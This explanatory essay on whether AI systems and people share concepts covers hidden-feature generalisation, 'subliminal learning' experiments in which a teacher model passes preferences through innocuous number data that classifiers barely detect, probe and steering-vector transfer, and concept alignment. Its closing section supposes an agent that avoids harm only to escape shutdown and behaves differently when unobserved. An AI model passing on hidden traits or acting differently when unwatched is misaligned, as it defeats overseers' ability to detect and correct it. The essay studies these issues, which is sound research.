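GPT-4's colour ratings closely matched people's, but two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. They may agree in every situation anyone has tested and disagree in the next one, because their internals generalise differently from the tested cases. This is the strongest case against the view that relations alone are enough for two agents to share a concept.

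### A green tomato

Suppose two classifiers learn the word "red" from pictures of tomatoes, strawberries, lemons and limes. One responds to hue. The other responds to the type of object and labels every tomato and strawberry "red". Every tomato and strawberry in the training pictures is ripe, so both classifiers label all the pictures correctly. If each outputs 1 for red and 0 for anything else, they also have the same similarity matrix for these pictures. But the first labels a green tomato "not red", while the second labels it "red".

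Two more rules fit the training pictures equally well. One requires both a red hue and the right type of object, and the other requires only one of the two.

| Object | Hue rule | Type rule | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe tomato | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Lime | Not red | Not red | Not red | Not red |
| Green tomato | Not red | Red | Not red | Red |
| Lime painted red | Red | Not red | Not red | Red |

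Two yes-or-no features can occur in four combinations. Training covers two of these and leaves the other two open, so 2² = 4 rules fit the training data. With ten features there are 1,024 combinations, and even if training covered 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, would still fit.

Agents A and B have colour codes a quarter turn apart, but B undoes the turn before it speaks, so they would agree about any tomato, however unusual. The two classifiers differ in another way, because they compute different things. An observer who has only a similarity matrix for the tested objects can't tell which kind of difference she is dealing with.

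### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that agree on every possible input. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and the software bred new ones by varying the networks behind them. One line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a second network with the same layout, gave it random weights, and trained it to draw effectively the same skull. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

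Each hidden unit has a value at every pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units form a disorderly patchwork, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this representation fractured, because it splits one regularity into pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with things that should be independent.

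In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight usually left a picture that still looked like a skull. Changing some weights made the mouth taller or made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry.

A simpler example shows how two agents that agree everywhere before a correction may disagree after it. Suppose a picture should get brighter with distance from a vertical midline, and let x be the position to the right of that line. One network computes w|x|. The other computes ax on the right and −bx on the left. If w, a and b are all 1, the pictures are identical. Now suppose a teacher says the right side should be 20% brighter. The first network can only make this change by raising w to 1.2, which brightens both sides, while the second can raise a and leave the left side alone. Which response is better depends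 on whether the left side should have changed too.

Kumar and colleagues found disorder in the trained network when they examined single units, when they checked other combinations of units, and when they moved the weights in random directions. This makes it less likely that the network has a hidden symmetry that some rotation of its code would reveal. Their evidence is still limited, because they analyse only three pictures in depth and each network has learned only one picture, which makes these networks very different from large language models.

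Kumar and colleagues offer an example from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this to show that it used different procedures for the two sums. This is weak evidence, since a single procedure could also fail if it received a less accurate representation of the animals. They acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracture may remain inside. If it does, tests of behaviour alone may miss it.

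### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one language model can pick up another's preference from data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. The journal Nature published the latest version in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The experiment was repeated on openly available models by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. It works like this:

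1. An instruction to love owls, for example, turns a model into the teacher.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter discards any continuation that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. A student, which is a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on these numbers.
5. A control student trains on numbers from a model that had no such instruction.
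6. The researchers ask both students to name their favourite animal.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed that students often come to favour the teacher's animal. When the preference was for a politician, one control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student whose teacher favoured him named him in about 78%. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them, and another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

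A simple classifier could barely tell a teacher's number sequences from the control sequences. Its AUC was 0.53, which means it gave a random teacher sequence a higher score than a random control sequence 53% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers a teacher's instruction from its data, even when students don't pick up the preference. So the data does contain information about the preference, but a student may be unable to use it.

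Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting model helps. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step that changes its weights by Δ_T. Let J describe how the output for some unrelated input changes with each weight. To a close approximation, the teacher's output for that input then changes by JΔ_T. If the student takes one step towards the teacher's new output, using squared error, its weights change by

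Δ_S = αJᵀJΔ_T,

where α is the size of the step. The dot product of the two changes is therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = α‖JΔ_T‖²,

which can't be negative. Since the teacher moved in the direction that most reduces its own loss (the measure of error on whatever it was learning), the student's step can't increase that loss either, as long as both steps are small. Usually it reduces the loss, whatever the input was about.

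For example, suppose each model has two weights, with Δ_T = (1, 2), J = (1, −1) and α = 1. The teacher's output changes by −1, and the student's weights change by (−1, 1). The student's first weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product is −1 + 2 = 1, so overall the student moves in the teacher's direction. Suppose another student starts with different weights that give the same initial output, but its J is (1, 1). To imitate the same change, it moves its weights by (−1, −1), and the dot product is −3. It learns the same change on this input but moves away from the teacher in other respects. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes the general point that a shared starting point gives teacher and student the same J.

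The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the effect lasts, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits through the first ten. The student started with the same weights as the teacher, saw only random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

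At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the change that would best imitate the teacher with the one that would best improve digit recognition. The two changes pointed in slightly similar directions in 78% of steps, though their average cosine was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digits, the student imitated the three outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, so the tiny overlap caused the student to learn digits in this experiment.

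Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is required. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, still found transfer, though weaker, without one. They used versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their original training texts, or both. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

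| What teacher and student had in common | Students affected | Median rise in probability among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of texts only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The theorem applies only to the first row, because models that start from the same random weights have drifted apart by the end of their original training. Part of the weaker transfer probably comes from patterns that any model could learn. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40–92% of the original effect, while students from a second family, OLMo, showed only 5–36%.

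Sharing the teacher's model also mattered less when students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of its numbers, because those probabilities cover animal names and so leave the preference less hidden. When Tang and colleagues limited training to the teacher's ten likeliest words at each point and removed animal names, some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model, but almost none passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

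Even a shared model doesn't guarantee the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned students under one standing instruction and tested them under others. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the instruction it had trained with, 20% under a different one and 13% with none. Before training, the figure was 9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all of Pythia's weights, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

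It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if the teacher always loves owls, researchers can't tell whether the student has acquired the preference or only a readiness to mention owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students of a teacher with a favourite colour often shift towards related colours too, sometimes more than towards the favourite itself. The hidden channel seems to affect related concepts as well, not just one word.

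These experiments show why comparing agents only by their current behaviour can be misleading. Two students could give the same answers today, train on the same numbers, and end up with different preferences because only one has the teacher's internals. They also show a drawback of sharing internals, which is that a teacher can pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading what it wrote.

### Moving probes and steering vectors

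Researchers can also test whether internal differences matter by taking a direction that works in one model and trying it in another. A probe is a direction that detects a concept. The more a hidden state points that way, the more likely the concept is present. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour, for example to make its answers more positive.

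Moving a probe directly from one model to another works poorly, as we would expect when the models encode information differently. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes directly between a Llama and a Mistral model whose hidden states have the same number of entries. The average AUC was 0.64, where 0.50 is guessing. Describing both models' states by their similarities to 300 shared anchors raised it to 0.84.

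Researchers can also learn a map M from model A's hidden states to model B's. A steering vector v for A then becomes Mv in B. A probe w trained on A's states needs a reverse map N, which converts B's states back to A's, so the probe for B is Nᵀw. For example, if B's second coordinate is three times as large as A's, the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 3) and the probe (1, 1) becomes (1, ⅓).

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted such maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, using neutral texts with no labels for the concepts. They then moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment in both directions between each pair of models. The imported probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if the model's own probe had an AUC of 0.97, an imported probe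 with an AUC of 0.90 would keep 0.40/0.47, or 85%, since chance is 0.5. The steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect, less than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases.

So the models seem more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it affects their behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker are cautious about this, since nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance, and imperfect maps may explain part of the loss. But detection and steering also differed within each model. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of a simpler vector, the difference between the average state for true answers and the average for false ones. A probe can succeed by using any feature that correlates with truth, even one that doesn't affect the model's answers.

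Transfer can also be uneven between models of the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that change the language of a reply from a smaller Gemma model to a larger one. The transferred vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

In a larger study, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) represented each word by the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between two language models' vectors on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words. They judged each transferred vector by its effects on other words. Pushing a model towards "dog", for example, should increase its tendency to produce "puppy" more than "carburetor". In late layers, these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with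 those of the receiving model's own vector, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate.

This gives some support to the relationalist view, because a rotation preserves the relations within a set of vectors. But these relations are among ways of changing a model's output, not among its responses to inputs. They also carried over less well between language models and image classifiers trained without any text. Vectors transferred from language models to classifiers had 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and the corresponding figure in the other direction was 20%. Even the best linear map raised these figures only to 27% and 23%.

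### Counting relations to possible situations

A relationalist can reply that all these differences are relational. The two classifiers of "red" differ before anyone shows them a green tomato, because one would label it red and the other wouldn't. If a concept's relations include its links to possible situations, the classifiers never had the same relational structure. They only seemed to because we had compared them on too few objects.

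The reply can also cover learning, since a correction is a situation an agent can face. The two networks in the brightness example would respond to it differently. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly distinguishes representations that agree on observed cases from the smaller set that also agree when someone intervenes.

However, including corrections changes which codes count as equivalent. Suppose two networks each multiply their input x by u and then by v. The first has u = v = 1 and the second has u = 3 and v = ⅓, so both output x. If we train both to output 2 when x is 1, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 brings the first network's output to 1.21 and the second's to 1.92. More training would close this gap, but until then the networks disagree because of a difference in scale that had no effect on their behaviour before training. A relationalist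 must decide whether the speed of learning is one of the relations that matter.

If every possible intervention counts, including changes to single weights, two systems share a concept only if each part of one has a counterpart with the same effects in the other. That is close to requiring the same internals, so the view loses most of its point. The reply is more useful if it includes only situations the agents could actually meet, including corrections. The Picbreeder skull and its imitation would then differ only if they responded differently to further training, and a different response to a weight changed by hand would not be enough.

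Even with this version, no finite set of tests can confirm that two agents share a concept if the possible situations are unlimited, because they might still disagree on an untested one. Goodman's "grue" raises the same problem for a single word. Parents already face it when they teach a child "red", and a word such as "harm" leaves many more cases open.

Tests can still provide good evidence. If two agents disagreed in 1% of the situations they normally meet, they would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of agreeing in all of 300 randomly chosen ones. So 300 agreements in a row are good evidence that they disagree in fewer than 1% of these situations. But the agreements provide very little evidence about situations that hardly ever occur in the sample, such as green tomatoes in a shop that sells only ripe ones.

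Well-chosen tests can reveal more than random ones. A green tomato and a lime painted red are enough to tell all four rules for "red" apart, but an observer has to suspect that hue and type matter before she would choose them. Looking inside the classifiers could give her that idea, so internals can be useful evidence about untested situations even if agents don't have to share them. Exact copies will respond alike to the same inputs, so they don't need to be tested for this, but they are also the most open to subliminal learning.

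A probe might find hue even in the hidden states of the classifier that sorts by type, because a network can encode information without using it. She could learn more by changing the encoded hue and checking whether the label changed. This test would also cover a limited number of cases, but it could reveal the classifier's mistake before anyone showed it a green tomato.

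## What must an AI system share to act on human concepts and values?

An AI system that misapplies concepts such as "harm" or "consent" could do a great deal of damage. Debates about how such systems should behave are mostly about which goals and whose values they should have. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that concepts have to come first. People value things as they conceive of them, so a system that divides up the world differently can't share their values, whatever goals we give it. Experiments support a version of this claim. The systems tested needed human-like relations between situations and some anchors, but not human internal representations.

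### Why concepts might have to come first

Young children often think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult might want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about which division is fair. They have the same value, but the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. Rane, Bruna and colleagues think that AI systems can differ from us in similar ways while using our words. They mention an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. A robot that used this classifier to keep wolves away from sheep might respond to snow instead of wolves.

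Their proposed goal is for people to talk with AI systems as effectively as with each other. Fluent language alone doesn't show that a system has reached it, because many meanings can fit the same use of a word, as in Quine's rabbit example. They look instead for a "shared conceptual structure" and links between words and experience. This doesn't require identical representations. Two people can understand each other when they talk about apples even if one thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a tart green one.

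Values plausibly depend on concepts, so a mistake about someone's concepts would lead to a mistake about their values. But this doesn't mean that people must learn concepts before values. Children learn what counts as harm partly by finding out what other people object to, so they acquire the concept and the value together.

### Why did Alice go to the fast-food restaurant?

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe a mistake of this kind in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that Alice knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

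Working out someone's goals from their behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In the standard method, the observer uses Bayes' rule to find which rewards R would best explain a person's path ζ, assuming that the person plans with an accurate map. Rane and colleagues let the observer infer the person's own map, T̃, at the same time:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

Suppose the observer watches Alice in three neighbourhoods. In two of them, the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she chooses the restaurant. In the third, a street leads to the bakery, and she goes there. Suppose also that people choose the place they prefer 90% of the time when both seem reachable, and that the observer starts with no opinion about Alice's taste or knowledge.

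| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes Alice knows about the buildings compares only the two "yes" rows and gives the bakery a probability of 0.009/0.090, or 10%. An observer who considers all four rows gives it 0.909/1.09, or 83%.

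Rane and colleagues simulated people in small mazes where some blocks had passable notches, like the unlocked buildings. When a simulated person overlooked the notches and reached her preferred goal in only one maze out of three, the standard method picked the wrong goal with high confidence. The method that also inferred her map picked the right one. Of 100 people shown the same paths, 70% identified the preferred goal in this case and 98–99% did in three easier cases. However, the instructions had warned participants that notches are hard to see and that some people might not pay attention to them. The experiment therefore shows that people can take another person's map into account, but not that they would do so unprompted.

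They also give an upper limit on how much reward an observer could lose by ignoring the person's map:

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁.

Here γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and the last factor is the largest difference between the true map T and the person's map for any single move. If γ is 0.9 and R_max is 1, the limit is 90 times that difference. A door that Alice wrongly thinks is locked gives the largest possible difference, 2, so the limit is 180. But total rewards here can only range from −10 to 10, so no mistake could reduce the total by more than 20. The limit is informative only for small errors in the map, and the simulations are better evidence about cases like Alice's.

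The observer in this example needs to represent both the city as it is and the city as Alice pictures it. He doesn't need her inner codes, and he would gain nothing by replacing his map with hers. Alice arguably has the same concept of an unlocked building as he does and lacks only a fact about this one. The example therefore supports a broader point than concept alignment, that a system must know how people see their situation to infer what they want. For example, Rane and colleagues point out that people who don't apply for financial support may not know they are eligible.

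### Human-like similarities and learning from few examples

Someone who teaches an AI system a new concept can usually give only a few examples, so it matters whether the system generalises from them as a person would. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) analyse this with a game. A teacher sees a new object that a student can't see, and tells the student which of two familiar objects it resembles more. The teacher then does the same for other pairs of familiar objects.

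If the student's own sense of similarity disagrees with the teacher's in a share ε of such comparisons, each answer is like a bit sent down a line that flips it with probability ε. The useful information per answer is

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

Each answer provides 1 bit of information when ε, the student's rate of disagreement, is 0. It provides about 0.53 bits when ε is 0.1 and none when ε is 0.5, so a student who disagrees 10% of the time needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one who always agrees. When ε is 0.9, each answer again provides about 0.53 bits, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong for her can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which both high and low alignment are better than medium alignment.

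Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image classifiers, using over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They gave each classifier between 1 and 80 examples of each of 100 kinds of object. The most human-like classifiers learned best, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. Accuracy on unusual pictures followed the same pattern:

| Pictures | Five most human-like | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
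|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These averages don't account for some classifiers being better in general. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjusted for accuracy on ordinary pictures, the relationship remained but was weak, with correlations of about 0.17 to 0.24 between accuracy on these pictures and the squared distance from average alignment. The link with few-shot learning was also weaker for pictures of clothing than for everyday objects, and weaker still for handwritten digits.

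The theory may not explain why the least human-like classifiers succeeded. A classifier whose similarity judgments were unrelated to people's would disagree with them about half the time, which puts it at the bottom of the U. To benefit as the theory describes, a classifier would have to disagree more often than that, and its training would have to exploit the disagreement. A simpler possibility is that some designs learn well for reasons unrelated to alignment. All the BEiT classifiers had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

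Sucholutsky and Griffiths use "alignment" to mean agreement about which things are alike, so it concerns relations. They conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They add that human similarity judgments may not help at all with problems people are bad at, such as protein folding.

### Learning values from a table of similarities

Suppose a household robot steals some candy and its owner tells it off. We would like the robot to conclude that it shouldn't steal a purse either, without having to steal one first. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether judging similarity as humans do helps with this kind of inference.

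The only information the agents had about a new action was its similarity to other actions. They used kernel regression to predict its score from the scores of similar actions. In the simplest case, the agent has a score for only one action and multiplies it by that action's similarity to the new one. If stealing candy scores −2 and the agent's similarity between stealing candy and stealing a purse is 0.8, it predicts −1.6 for stealing the purse. If the similarity is only 0.1, it predicts −0.2 and may well steal the purse.

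Wynn and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each one was from 0 to 100. They took similarity matrices for the actions from a range of language models and gave each agent one matrix. The agent then made 1,000 choices, each time picking one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and receiving roughly the human rating as its reward. Finally, it chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

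Agents whose matrices were closer to people's similarity judgments earned higher ratings and chose fewer actions rated below 50, both while learning and on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues also shifted each model's matrix gradually towards the human one, and performance improved for every model. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the similarities themselves improved performance, rather than other strengths of the better language models.

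The benefit extended to most of the ten values they tested, which included honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action. Human-like similarities didn't significantly help with new actions there, perhaps because difficulty depends on the person. In a control test where the reward was the number of characters in the description, human-like similarities were not the best guide.

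The simulations by Wynn and colleagues are weaker evidence. Alignment correlated with average reward at 0.65 to 0.75, but they had computed the ideal similarity matrix from the moral scores, so an agent with that matrix already had much of the answer. The simulations do show that a bad matrix can be worse than none, because agents below a certain level of alignment did worse than a standard method that learned about each action separately.

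Wynn and colleagues also let nine chat models choose the actions directly. The models rarely chose immoral ones, and the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1. The models' earlier training had probably made the task too easy to reveal much.

The agents that learned from a similarity matrix shared no codes with humans, since each action was just a row of numbers in a table. But they did have anchors, because Wynn and colleagues told them which row stood for which action, and the ratings linked those actions to what people value. These people were English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the agents learned an average of that group's values.

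### Giving vision models human similarities

If human-like relations are useful, we could try to train them into a system. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this with vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They had noticed that these models represent similar things, such as breeds of dog, fairly well but represent broader relations poorly. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures, instead of near other animals.

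The training used odd-one-out judgments, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that fits least well with the others. It had four steps:

1. Adjust a large vision model, the teacher, so that its similarities predict people's choices among pictures of 1,854 objects.
2. Use the teacher to group a large collection of photographs, and draw sets of three, with two from one group and one from another.
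3. Turn the teacher's three similarities in each set into probabilities that each pair is the most alike.
4. Train other vision models, the students, until their own similarities give roughly the same probabilities.

For example, suppose the teacher's similarity is 2 for lizard and dog, 1 for lizard and leaf, and 0 for dog and leaf. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A student can match these with any code that has the same similarities, including a rotated version of the teacher's. The training also penalised students for moving far from their own original weights, which discouraged them from becoming copies of the teacher.

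Muttenthaler and colleagues then collected new judgments from 473 people. The table shows how often the students chose the same odd one out as most people did. Guessing would match 33% of the time.

| Type of comparison | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
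| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The students could score higher than people because both were scored against the majority's answer, and individuals often disagree with the majority. Training helped most with very different categories, where the original models had been weakest.

It also improved the models in ways that nobody had trained them for. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs that fool most classifiers, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models because the researchers changed the similarities and then measured the result. However, some of the gain might come from the teacher's general quality.

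None of this involved values, and overall similarity can be a poor guide to them. A lizard is more like a dog than like a leaf, but someone allergic to dogs would rather live with a lizard than with a dog. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context and that judgments may differ between people and cultures.

### When can one agent's concept be translated into another's?

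Experiments can show that concepts match in the systems tested, but we would also like to know when a match is guaranteed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about this for latent variables, which are quantities, such as the temperature of a gas, that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

Suppose that the tomatoes in a box are either all ripe or all unripe, and that their exact shades vary a little. Let X₁ and X₂ be the shades of two tomatoes from the same box, and let Λ be a person's concept of whether the box is ripe. Λ meets two conditions:

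- **Mediation:** Once we know Λ, the shade of one tomato tells us nothing more about the shade of the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** Either tomato alone is enough to determine Λ, since one look shows whether the box is ripe.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets both conditions. Suppose an AI system explains the shades with a different latent variable, M, the number of days since the farmer picked the tomatoes. The theorem assumes that M satisfies mediation and that the person and the AI give the same probability to every combination of the observables X₁ and X₂. It follows that Λ is a function of M, so anyone who knew M could work out Λ.

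We can read off ripeness from either tomato, and the two readings always agree. But given M, the two tomatoes are independent, and independent quantities are guaranteed to agree only if neither varies. So once M is fixed, ripeness must be fixed too. The translation from M to ripeness might be that tomatoes are ripe from the sixth day. We can't translate back, because knowing that a box is ripe doesn't tell us the day. If both latent variables are natural, each is a function of the other.

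Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a latent variable satisfying mediation is guaranteed to be translatable only if it is natural. The AI might use either X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, since once we know one of them, the other gives no further information about it. A concept that can be recovered from whichever latent variable the AI uses must therefore be recoverable from either observable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

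The theorem requires the agents to share predictions about the same two parts of the world, which serve as a kind of anchor. They don't have to share codes, or even have similar relations among their other concepts.

Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of uncertainty, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. If M misses mediation by at most ε_med, and either observable alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ, then

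H(Λ | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(Λ | M) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once we know M.

In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Let Λ be the side that came up more often in the first batch, and let M be the coin's bias. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ, and mediation holds exactly, so M leaves at most about 0.12 bits. This average uncertainty is small, but most of it comes from the roughly 6% of coins that are nearly fair. For those coins, knowing the bias barely helps predict which side came up more often. A translation can therefore be very good on average and still fail in borderline cases, which for a concept such as harm may be the cases people most need to settle.

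The assumption that the agents' predictions agree exactly is harder to relax. Wentworth acknowledges that the theorem can fail if the predictions agree only approximately, although he thinks partial workarounds exist. A powerful AI would presumably predict many things better than we do, so exact agreement is unlikely in the cases that worry people most.

A natural latent may also not exist. For example, if a patient's face alone or medical chart alone doesn't make clear whether she is in pain, then pain fails the redundancy condition for those observables. Even when a translation exists, the theorem doesn't supply it, so the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latent variables.

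### Would a powerful AI's concepts be alien?

Wentworth and Lorell believe that concepts mostly converge in practice. They point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the babies hadn't already narrowed down the likely meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, is more doubtful. In 2022 he wrote that the contents of an AI's mind were probably so alien that little would translate into human thought.

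Yudkowsky took a more graded view in a 2024 exchange with Wentworth. He expected an AI's concepts to match ours to some extent when they serve only to predict the natural world, so it might well have a concept of electrons. He expected a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own makeup. His example is "easy to understand". An AI that experiences nothing like effort might lack this concept and instead sort problems by which of its methods work on them. Yudkowsky thinks human values are heavily reflective, and that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is too.

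Wentworth replied about a year and a half later and agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as we do. But he thought "easy for a human to understand" may be a useful concept for any system that has to predict people, and that we could use it as long as we didn't expect the AI to care about it. He also thought that corrigibility might not be reflective after all, and that the first important uses of powerful AI would be in science and engineering, where reflective concepts matter less.

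Other participants supported Wentworth's point about prediction. What people value affects what they do, so a system that predicts them well will probably represent their values. It may also represent ideals that people fail to live up to, because these can help it predict behavior, just as knowing the right answer to a sum helps a teacher predict her pupils' mistakes. Another participant argued that an AI with wholly alien concepts couldn't learn from our science books either, and would need a long time to become dangerous. That is a reasonable reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 view, but not to his later view that an AI could understand our physics and still misunderstand our values.

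A more troubling objection is that human values may not be coherent enough to extend to very unfamiliar situations. People's stated values often differ from their choices, and neither may determine what they would want in a radically different world. In that case, even an AI that matched humans in every relevant way would have no human answer to follow.

The chat models that rarely chose immoral actions are evidence that systems trained on human text can grasp ordinary wrongdoing. They are weaker evidence about unusual cases or systems that learn mainly in other ways. An AI that knew about effort or pain without experiencing them might be like a blind person who knows a great deal about colour. It might understand these concepts well in general and still need people to check its judgment in new cases.

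### Understanding harm without caring about it

Yudkowsky has a separate worry, which is that training may not reliably give an AI the goals its builders intend, even if it has concepts that match ours. Suppose that two delivery robots have identical networks for estimating harm, and that each chooses the route with the highest value of

minutes saved − w × expected harm.

Suppose two robots score each route as the minutes it saves minus w times its expected harm. A route through a crowd saves 10 minutes and has an expected harm of 3, while a quiet street saves no time and harms nobody, so it scores 0. The robot with w = 5 gives the crowded route a score of 10 − 15 = −5 and takes the quiet street. The robot with w = 0 gives it a score of 10 and drives through the crowd. Both robots give the same answer whenever someone asks them what is harmful. They share the relations, the anchors and even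 the codes for harm, but only the first robot gives harm any weight when it chooses a route.

It seems natural to say that the second robot understands harm and disregards it. We could no longer say this if we counted a concept's effects on action as part of its role, because the robots would then not share the concept. Distinguishing misunderstanding from disregard is also useful because they call for different remedies. More examples of harm would help a robot that misjudges what is harmful, but not one that judges correctly and has a w of 0.

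A better concept of harm can make a system more dangerous. Wynn and colleagues' agents sought out moral actions because the researchers rewarded them for doing so. Kernel regression predicts a new action's score as a weighted sum of known scores, so reversing the sign of every known score would reverse every prediction. If an agent with human-like similarity judgments had learned to like stealing candy, it would readily extend that preference to stealing a purse.

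To find out how much weight a system gives to harm, researchers have to see what it chooses when causing harm would be useful to it. They could also alter its internal estimate of harm and check whether its choice changes. The robot with a w of 0 wouldn't change its choice. But a robot that cares nothing about harm and only wants to avoid being switched off might, because it would expect people to object to a more harmful route. To tell that robot from one that does care about harm, researchers would need to test it in situations where it expects nobody to find out.

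## How do agents keep their words matched while they learn?

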